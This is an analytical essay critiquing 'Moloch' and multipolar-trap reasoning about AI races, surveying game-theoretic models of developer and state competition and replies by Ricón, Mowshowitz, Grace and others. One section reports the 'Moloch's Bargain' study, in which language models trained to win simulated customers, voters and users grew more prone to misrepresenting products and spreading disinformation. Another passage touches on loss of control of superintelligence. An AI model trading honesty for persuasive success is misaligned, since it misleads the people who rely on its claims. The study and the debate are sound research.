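# Critiques of "Moloch" and multipolar trap reasoning about AI risk

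## The argument that competition traps AI developers

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each of several competitors gains by sacrificing something they all value, so that all end up worse off. Many people use the idea to explain the AI race, in which companies or states develop advanced AI quickly to be ahead of rivals. According to this explanation, the leaders of a laboratory may believe that the technology is dangerous and still press on, because a less careful rival would take the lead if they stopped alone. The trap is popularly called "Moloch", after "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for the machinery of modern civilisation. Alexander uses it for competitive pressure that makes people produce results none of them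 wants. He thinks that picturing the system as a demon makes it easier to notice that nobody chose the outcome.

### Equilibrium and two kinds of game

The argument rests on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their choice alone. It can still be bad for every player. AI Safety Book's *Game Theory*, a chapter of a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, uses this fact to explain why AI races might continue even when all parties agree that they risk catastrophe. When each party makes the best choice given what the others are doing, the result can be worse for everyone than if they had chosen differently together.

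In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so both defect and get 1. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in succession. The colleagues often cooperated. The mathematician John Nash remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in a single round.

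In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other, so their expectations determine which equilibrium they reach. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either works. In other games, some equilibria are better than others. Two hunters who can catch a stag only together may each settle for a hare because neither trusts the other to turn up. A believable promise is enough to move both hunters to the better outcome, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by breaking the promise. The primer *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* classifies AI problems by whether individual and collective interests conflict. They conflict in adversarial competition but not in agreeing on common technical platforms, and cooperation is generally easier where interests converge.

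### "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander's first illustration is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the rules, but none can safely stop following them because each expects the others to enforce them.

His general definition adds competition. People competing for something get an opportunity to gain more of it by giving up some other value. Those who take the opportunity prosper and those who refuse die out. Eventually "everyone's relative status is about the same as before", but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. The process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

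The clearest example of the mechanism is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, which Alexander took from his own older text, *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, the pollution stops and each farm makes $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches off his filter. He earns $999, everyone else earns $699, and the others begin to copy him. By the time four hundred farms have disconnected, Steve earns $600, less than he made when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still run filters make $300. Steve then persuades everyone to sign a pact to use filters, except a farmer named Mike, who now earns the $999, and the farmers who signed start switching off their filters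 again.

If *k* farms are polluting, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 however many others are polluting. He also costs the other 999 farms $1 each. Every farmer therefore has a reason to switch off, and the only equilibrium is the one in which all thousand pollute and earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, since waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to filter. His real example is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no fisherman wanted to catch less while competitors caught what he left. When Alexander reposted the FAQ, he wrote that it no longer completely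 reflected his views, though he did not think anything in it was outright false.

The lake is one of ten examples of intense competition in the essay. The others include arms races, sweatshops, cancer cells and an island of rats, where the rats that give up art to forage leave more descendants until no rat makes art. Four further examples (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress) involve weaker competition. Participants can survive without matching the rest, but none can reach the better arrangement alone. For example, a scientist who adopts stricter statistical methods while colleagues do not will have fewer striking results to publish. Critics have objected that the examples differ in kind. An early reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that the outlook is much less bleak if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of wholly selfish.

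Alexander gives four reasons why traps, if they are so common, have not reduced life everywhere to bare subsistence. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more than they can eat, and he thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so past a certain point harsher treatment no longer benefits him. The third is that many competitions reward the satisfaction of human wants. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let its quality or its wages fall too far, or its American customers and its Ethiopian workers will go elsewhere. The fourth is coordination, which he describes as agreements plus some means of enforcing them. Governments supply both, as do guilds, religions and students who shun cheats.

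The essay allows that competition often serves people, but Alexander claims that it does so only while the competitors need those people. If a pesticide raises yields but sickens customers who have never heard of it, the plantation will sacrifice their health. If five workers apply for every job, employers will cut wages. Competition never protected a rare bird whose habitat neither the customers nor the workers care about.

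He expects technology to weaken all four restraints, because new techniques often create opportunities to sacrifice some value for an advantage. Robots need neither food nor sleep. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and would multiply until they had used up any surplus. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, most humans will have no labour to sell and little money to spend, so companies will gain nothing by pleasing them. Better propaganda would make winning votes depend less on governing well. He is more divided about coordination. The internet helps people to organise, but coordination works only when the people coordinating hold most of the force, and a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, would have more power than everyone else together.

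Alexander thinks that without some extraordinary effort, the process ends either with a superintelligence that destroys everything else in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, or with copied minds that compete until they have edited out of themselves whatever doesn't help them win. He argues that a country can't escape by isolating itself and governing wisely, because outside competitors would overtake it. He considers monarchy as a way out, reasoning that a king has already won every competition and no longer has to compete. This is doubtful, since a king has to keep his generals and officials loyal, and Alexander himself adds that the country would be at the mercy of one man's whims.

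Alexander concludes that only a "Gardener" could end such traps for good. By this he means a superintelligence with human values and enough power to suppress all competition, including competition for its own place. He takes his premise from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that an AI able to design better AIs might improve so quickly that it ended up far ahead of everything else. If several systems were likely to do this at once, Alexander writes, "we would be super-doomed". His remedy therefore depends on a forecast about the speed of AI progress as well as on his analysis of traps, so a reader can accept the analysis without accepting the remedy.

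### From fish farms to AI laboratories

The AI version of the argument is slightly older than the essay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

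The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, the team already wins one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

with full safety whenever the formula gives 1 or more. Put in two teams, full enmity and μ = 1. Each team settles on a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. A team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, when full safety on both sides would have given it 0.5. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

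But under the same formula, some races do no harm. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, both take every precaution, even without an enforced agreement. The trap arises only when cutting corners gains a lot of ground and the teams badly want to beat each other. More information can also increase the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. The report suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Its model gives no team the option of staying out of the race. Katja Grace later asked whether staying out might serve a team better, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in 2022.

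Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in making their systems safe, secure and good for society. They treated this as a collective action problem that companies could solve, and looked for conditions that make cooperation more likely.

In August 2022, Alexander used the argument to oppose slowing AI development. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. Part of his answer was that a campaign of shame would do most harm to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected the lead to pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety, and he asked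 whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were made up, he said, and he allowed that a gap of thirty years might leave time for a revolution in safety methods. That is a large concession, because it makes the answer depend on how much time a slowdown gains as well as on who falls behind. He thought a deal with China would be very hard, but when policy researchers asked him whether it would be harder than the technical problem of aligning AI with human aims, he conceded that they had a point.

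The history in the same post fits the trap fairly well. People worried about AI safety had helped found all three companies he named. He speculated that DeepMind's founders had hoped to prevent a race by gathering the talent in one careful team. The founding of OpenAI then probably started one, and Anthropic began when safety researchers left OpenAI to build something more cautious. In a later essay, Alexander argued that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing its lead. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, his reasons were that such rules would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model and that the country had about ten times China's computing power.

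Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) devoted a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* to this argument. They wrote that developers who follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower, and that even companies that want to take care are likely to give in to competitive pressure. They drew their evidence from other industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. To extend the argument to governments, they suggested that military leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Those figures are invented, and the example is persuasive only if the leaders regard defeat as close to extinction,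 which Hendrycks and colleagues think people at war often do.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their industrial cases do not support so strong a conclusion. The cases make it plausible that competition erodes safety, but the next chapter describes the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters, which happened with little competitive pressure, so competition is not the only cause of catastrophes. They also granted that competition between companies can produce more useful products. They thought the race could be ended without a Gardener, and proposed safety regulation, international agreements with verification, and perhaps a joint public project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

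The argument is still in use. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the original game, models the competition to build AI of broadly human ability as a prisoner's dilemma. Some leaders of AI companies also appear to believe a version of the argument. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of these companies are frightened of what they are a few years from building and want something to intervene and defuse the race, but generally do not believe this is possible. His testimony is published on openparliament.ca.

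## Whether the argument groups unlike problems and overlooks useful competition

In December 2015 José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, went through Alexander's examples one by one and concluded that they do not share a cause. Cancer most clearly doesn't fit, because it results from a molecular process going wrong, not from a cell's choice. Ricón adds that even if cells could choose, none would have a reason to start a tumour, because the cell would die with the body. Corporate welfare survives because the companies that receive it, and often their employees, want it, so it is not an outcome that nobody wants. A sweatshop owner who does not care about his workers would treat them badly even without rivals.

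Ricón attributes other examples to ignorance. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a banknote but the runner-up must pay as well, and the bidding can run far past the note's value. One person can prevent this by explaining the rules beforehand. Ricón gives a similar explanation for the adoption of farming, which Alexander presents as a trap that made life worse. He says early societies glorified war and did not understand diet. This is less convincing, because a tribe that knew foraging was healthier could still have lost its land to farmers, a point he partly concedes later in the post.

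He accepts that some traps are real, including education and, to a lesser degree, science. But he objects that Alexander uses many problems people know how to solve to support his case about two that nobody knows how to solve, superintelligence and copied minds. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but it weakens the argument about AI companies less. That argument doesn't rely on the examples of cancer or sweatshops, but on whether developers face the same incentives as the fish farmers.

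### Different causes, different remedies

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts institutional failures into three kinds. In the first, decision-makers gain little from deciding well. In the second, they lack information that someone else has, or cannot tell whether to trust it. In the third, everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium although a better one exists. He admits that the scheme is somewhat arbitrary and that he has to force some failures to fit it.

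His main example combines all three. For decades, American hospitals gave babies who could not digest food an intravenous formula whose fat came from soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Running a larger trial would have earned researchers little credit, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than confirmations. Parents and voters could not tell this warning from the many unsound ones. And no scientist could safely ignore the journals' criteria while universities hired based on publication in them.

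The same sorting changes what one would do about AI. Suppose a company releases a model that helps a stranger commit fraud. The victim bears the loss, and a law that made the company pay would change its decision even if it had no rivals. A hospital that wants a carefully built diagnostic system but cannot identify one needs independent testing. An enforced agreement among developers is the natural remedy only where they cut corners because their rivals do and would willingly stop if the others stopped. A developer that thinks the danger is small and the prize is large is not trapped and would see no reason to sign, so somebody would have to persuade it or overrule it.

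A remedy for one cause can also make another worse. Openness helps the hospital, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile teams become more likely to cause a disaster when they learn each other's capabilities. Using a single name for all these problems makes such conflicts easy to miss.

Even bad equilibria differ in how much enforcement it takes to stay out of them. Yudkowsky imagines a rival to the classified-advertising site Craigslist that lets buyers and sellers rate each other. Everyone would be better off there, but anyone who moves alone finds an empty site. If all the users moved at once, none would want to go back. On Alexander's lake, by contrast, each farmer would gain by switching his filter off even if all the others kept theirs on. A common format for reporting AI accidents would probably need little enforcement once developers had adopted it, as with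 the website, but a promise to slow down would need more if developers really have the farmers' payoffs.

Ricón thinks a contract could solve even the lake problem. Steve's pact left Mike free to pollute. Under Ricón's contract, nobody has to run a filter until all thousand farmers have signed, and after that a court fines anyone who switches one off. If Mike refuses to sign, the contract lapses, everyone pollutes and he earns nothing, whereas he earns $700 if he signs. He could still demand a bribe of *P* dollars from each of the others. He would then make 700 + 999*P* and each of them 700 − *P*, but the lake would stay clean and still yield $700,000 in total. The contract's weakness is that every farmer can make the same demand, and nobody can bribe a thousand holdouts. Ricón leaves such disputes to the courts.

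Ricón's solution is closer to Alexander's than he suggests, since Alexander also relies on enforced agreements. They disagree about how large the enforcer has to be. A court could already hold AI companies in one country to a contract, but no court has comparable power over rival governments, so Ricón's example helps them less.

Competitors can also stop competing. Ricón's example is PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com, which agreed to merge in March 2000 because both feared a financial crash more than they feared each other. He accepts that the story may be idealised. Still, people who worry about AI hope for a similar outcome, in which rivals come to care more about a shared danger than about beating each other.

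### Why so much survives competition

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, grants much of Alexander's logic but denies that the present world works that way. In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, he argues that perfect competition destroys everything people value except the thing they compete on, and that since much of what people value survives, real competition must be imperfect. Perfect competition is an idealised market with many sellers, identical products, free entry and full information, in which price falls to the cost of production, so sellers cannot afford any kindness that costs money. Mowshowitz points out that farmers' markets, which a search engine gave him as a typical example of perfect competition, are highly imperfect.

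Mowshowitz answers nearly all of Alexander's fourteen examples with a counterexample, but concedes the one about Congress. In the best counterexamples, people resist real pressure. Local governments compete for business, but they regularly pass rules that businesses dislike. Alexander wrote that no scientist could safely adopt stricter statistics alone, and scientists have since worked together to expose weak results and raise standards. Most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and for a long time the United States complained that Europe and Japan spent too little. Europe and Japan could spend little because an ally protected them, which suggests that alliances can restrain an arms race but also that their members leave the cost to one another. Other counterexamples are weak. Most people do die of something other than cancer, but this has little bearing on competition,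 and Mowshowitz calls his own defence of education something of a cop-out.

The survival of valuable things does not by itself prove that competition is imperfect. Alexander's explanation is that the process has not finished and humanity is living on a temporary surplus. *Perfect Competition* replies that even poor societies of the past did not settle into permanent misery. When conditions became bad enough, people stopped raising children properly, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms. Eventually a new threat arrived, the order collapsed and another replaced it. A society that sacrifices everything to compete is therefore fragile. This is a good reason to doubt that traps continue uninterrupted to their end, but repeated collapses are still a serious danger if one of them could be final.

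The premise is also too strong as stated. In an ordinary competitive market, sellers lose their surplus, but buyers gain low prices. The post acknowledges this and limits its claim of total loss to a world where the buyers are also producers under the same pressure and have nothing left to spend. That description fits Alexander's future of copied minds but not today's economy.

AI developers are far from perfect competition. The leading models differ, entry is very expensive, and buyers know little about what happened during training. By Mowshowitz's reasoning, the developers should therefore have some slack, or room to do things that do not immediately help them compete, which they could use for safety. But the same post describes a harsher condition, "super-perfect" competition, in which sellers cannot easily leave the market and so produce more than it can profitably absorb. Its examples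 are ride-hailing companies and, at times in the past, airlines. Each firm paid to enter because it hoped to earn large profits later, but too many did the same, and they ended up unable to break even or quit. A laboratory that has spent heavily in the hope of a future lead is in a similar position, so having few rivals does not guarantee it slack.

*Perfect Competition* holds that people who expect ruthless competition often bring it about. It compares them to players who know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last. The players will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

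Competition among governments for investment provides an empirical test of the theory. Ricón cites Wheeler's 2001 study of foreign investment and air pollution in developing countries, and Prakash and Potoski's 2006 study of trade and ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard. He takes them as evidence that countries have not raced to the bottom in either area. He cites Olney's 2013 study of employment protection and foreign investment as some evidence that countries do compete by loosening labour rules, which he welcomes because he favours unregulated labour markets. If he reads these studies correctly, competitors do not always drop costly rules. But the good record on pollution does not show that AI rules will hold, because competition for investment apparently did weaken some labour rules.

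### When customers cannot see the harm

Alexander and his critics agree that markets often serve people, but disagree about how easily markets stop doing so. Alexander thinks a "tiny uncoupling" between selling to people and satisfying them is enough, as when the coffee plantation doesn't disclose its pesticide.

Ricón replies that an independent laboratory, the government or the customers would eventually find out and sue, and that growers who thought ahead would expect this. He admits that suing poor farmers in another country is hard, but thinks that rich countries deal easily with such cases at home. Mowshowitz observes that poisons do not keep turning up in coffee. Both replies are persuasive about a poison that works quickly enough for someone to trace it, but weaker about an ingredient that does its damage over thirty years, because the company may have taken its profits and its managers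 may have retired before anyone proves the connection.

They are weaker still when a harm leaves nobody able to sue. Both critics make an exception for advanced AI. Mowshowitz writes that his optimism "won't cut it against an AGI", meaning an AI of roughly human ability or more, and he treats a static, technologically advanced future as a separate and serious problem. Ricón offers no solution for superintelligence or copied minds, and says that people are quite safe until they arrive. Their posts therefore give reason not to despair about ordinary institutions, but little reason for confidence about the case that worries Alexander most.

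For less extreme harms, customers do give AI developers reasons to be careful. A business that loses its files to a faulty AI agent will look for another supplier. Developers of driverless cars have learned that accidents can be ruinous. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. But that harm was public and easy to trace, and a regulator acted on it. By contrast, buyers of the Ford Pinto, an industrial case that Hendrycks and colleagues use, could not see the danger in the fuel tank when they chose the car.

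El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how AI models change when they compete for an audience that cannot check their claims. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches. Another language model played twenty shoppers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the first model on the winning pitch. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' reasons. A separate model then checked the pitches for claims the product description did not support.

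El and Zou tested each of the two models for five kinds of harmful output. In nine of the ten cases, the harmful output became more common after training, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The rates often started low. Under the variant training, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

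The title implies that the models traded honesty for success, but the figures only partly support that. Under the simpler training, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, yet the trained model beat the untrained one in barely more than 50 per cent of contests. Llama won more social media contests after training while spreading less disinformation. The paper's summary also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, although Llama's own rise in disinformation was slightly larger.

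El and Zou also showed sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the skill the model learned from simulated shoppers carried over to human ones. This does not show that people were rewarding deception, because only about one in forty of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation. The simulated shoppers never received the product, so they could not return it, warn other shoppers or sue, which are the responses Ricón relies on. The experiment reproduces the plantation's position before anyone has tested the coffee. There, what sold better did differ from what served customers better, though only slightly in most cases.

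Lawsuits and lost sales might close much of that gap for faults that reach the customer, but they would do much less about a developer that skimped on keeping its next system under control. That risk falls on everyone, so a business choosing between two models bears only a tiny part of it. The business has little reason to pay more for the safer developer, even if it can tell which one that is. Unlike the rare bird on Alexander's plantation, though, the people at risk from AI can vote for laws that make developers bear more of the cost.

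## Whether racing serves the racers' own interests

A farmer on Alexander's lake gains by polluting, whatever the other farmers do. AI developers are in the same position only if building a dangerous system benefits the builder. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the likely effects of advanced AI, questioned whether it does in a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts. She had no strong view on whether anyone should take a particular step to slow AI down, though her first guess was "probably". She objected that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea with hardly any thought. Slowing down could mean less money for the whole field, a shift of researchers towards safer projects, or a halt to one kind of work until its developers had good reason to think it safe. She was partly answering Alexander, who had worried in August 2022 that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful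 companies.

### Three games

Grace compares three games in which two players decide whether to build. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, which she calls the suicide race, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. Neither gains by building, even if the other is about to.

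The third game combines them. If anyone builds, there is some chance, which Grace sets at 50 per cent, of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If they survive, a lone builder takes 10 from the other, as before. A lone builder therefore loses 1 by building and then has an equal chance of losing or gaining 10, for an expected result of −1. The other player loses 10 either way.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 per cent chance of disaster |
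|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |
| One builds alone: the builder | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| One builds alone: the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the last column, the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the other. Holding back is better if the other player holds back (0 against −1), and building is better if the other builds (−6 against −10).

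Under the same rules, if the chance of disaster is *p*, a lone builder expects 9 − 20*p*, two builders expect −1 − 10*p* each, and a player who holds back while the other builds always loses 10. Building is therefore better than holding back only if *p* is below 45 per cent when the other player holds back, or below 90 per cent when the other player builds. Below 45 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, from 45 to 90 per cent it is a coordination game, and above 90 per cent nobody gains by building.

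Grace says that she made up the numbers behind these thresholds, and that the loss from human extinction would not be ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from disaster is 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 8 per cent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma over a much smaller range of risks. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent because a second builder adds nothing to the danger in this game. A player who is sure that the other will build faces the same risk either way, and may as well compete for the prize.

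It is doubtful that a developer can join a race without raising the risk of disaster, since a second competitor gives the first a reason to hurry. Suppose disaster would mean a loss of 100, the expected gain from joining is 6, and a rival building alone would run a 30 per cent risk of disaster. Joining is then a mistake if it would raise the risk above 36 per cent. A developer who says that somebody will build the system anyway still has to ask how much danger its own entry adds.

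Even in a coordination game, a little distrust can start a race that neither player wants. With Grace's original numbers and a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player does better by building if they think the other is more than 20 per cent likely to build.

### When one side's caution protects the other

Grace also made a richer model in a spreadsheet. Each player divides effort between safety and speed, and some of each player's safety work also makes the other's AI safer. She chose figures that seem to favour racing. An unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from its makers', has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and has a 5 per cent chance of wasting even a safe AI, whereas the player would always use one well. The player still does best by putting everything into safety,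 even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero.

A simplified calculation shows why. It counts the best future as 1 and any bad or mediocre one as 0, and assumes that a safe AI turns out well in 95 per cent of cases and an unaligned one in 86 per cent. If both players ignore safety, the expected value is 0.86 whoever wins. A player who works only on safety gives up only the chance of winning with an unsafe AI. The rival wins, but half the safety work carries over. If this is treated as a 50 per cent chance that the rival's AI is safe, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.86, or about 0.91.

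The result depends heavily on the half that carries over. If rivals ignored each other's methods, or kept them secret, the player would gain nothing from the sacrifice. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that the best speed is far from obvious. In a May 2023 Time article, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person in the crowd thinks that sprinting could drown everyone, but that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go anyway.

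### Turning the case for racing against itself

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centres before the project succeeded. If the rival could steal the results instead, it would keep pace and the leader would gain little. A system able to overpower every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. To get so far ahead of others, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous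 power over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. An agreement could therefore hold even if inspections missed a great deal. They expect inspection to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need vast data centres that satellites can see, though they admit that more efficient training methods could change this.

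Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples suggests a much stricter standard for trust between states. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. The amount of trust that states need therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

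Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. If development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

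This first revision leaves the dilemma intact, since a lone racer still gets 4 instead of 3. In the second, more important revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. A state might have to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Racing against a restrained rival is then no better or worse than restraint, so the escape from the dilemma depends on a tie. They could have strengthened the case by also lowering the lone racer's payoff to reflect the danger of its own project. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a condition they consider unrealistic.

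Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing. Rendall and his coauthors also argue that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, which is a reason to doubt Katzke and Futerman's fear that a race would lead to an attack. But the same leaders are likely to underestimate the risk of losing control.

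### Nearly level rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose a moratorium, an agreed or self-imposed halt to a line of development. Each state either pauses or races. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which is a disaster for both states. Their choices depend on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the uncertainty of the technology and the severity of a disaster.

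If an AI disaster would be bad enough, two rival states will both pause without needing to trust each other. If it would be somewhat less bad, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to pause only if it expects the other to. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. If the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than disaster, both race, and no assurance from either side can prevent it.

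The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much fear of defeat this takes. The figures here assume that the winner takes everything, that both states are fairly sure how to build superintelligence, and that defeat counts as 0 and a safe victory as 1. Two evenly matched rivals are then bound to race only if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A small gap between them raises this limit, though never above about 3.1, because the state behind has more to gain from a sprint. For evenly matched rivals, the game is a coordination game if the ratio is between 1.6 and about 9, and both pause if it is higher. Leaders who thought extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would have no reason to race, provided that they accepted the 15 per cent.

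As of December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, and American laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. The United States therefore has a small lead, but the paper gives no way to convert months into its measure of a lead, so it is unclear which outcome applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closer to one another than the two countries are. If the paper's model also applies to companies, the danger of an unavoidable race may be greater among them.

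Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This affiliation matters little for the algebra, which anyone can check, but it gives more reason for caution about the paper's claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Roussel and colleagues base that claim on signs of growing concern, such as open letters, polls and new government safety institutes, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

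### Perceived risk, rival values and delay

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, and this could undo much of the case for restraint. In their model, the 15 per cent sets both a racing state's risk and the speed it gains. If the speed gain stayed the same but leaders put the risk at 1 per cent, level rivals would be bound to race unless they thought disaster about 38 times as bad as victory is good. The race could then look worthwhile to everyone in it even if it was against their interests. Some leaders might also see the danger and accept it, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested of military leaders who fear losing a war.

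A second reply concerns what the rival would do if it won. In a conversation in her AI Impacts essay, Grace suggests that any humans with a vast intelligence to help them would probably have a similar chance of creating a good world. A friend objects that the rival might be more foolish and lock in badly considered values. The friend adds that even if racing will very likely end in death, a great deal depends on who controls the future in the few cases where people survive. Grace admits that this is complicated and turns to a model.

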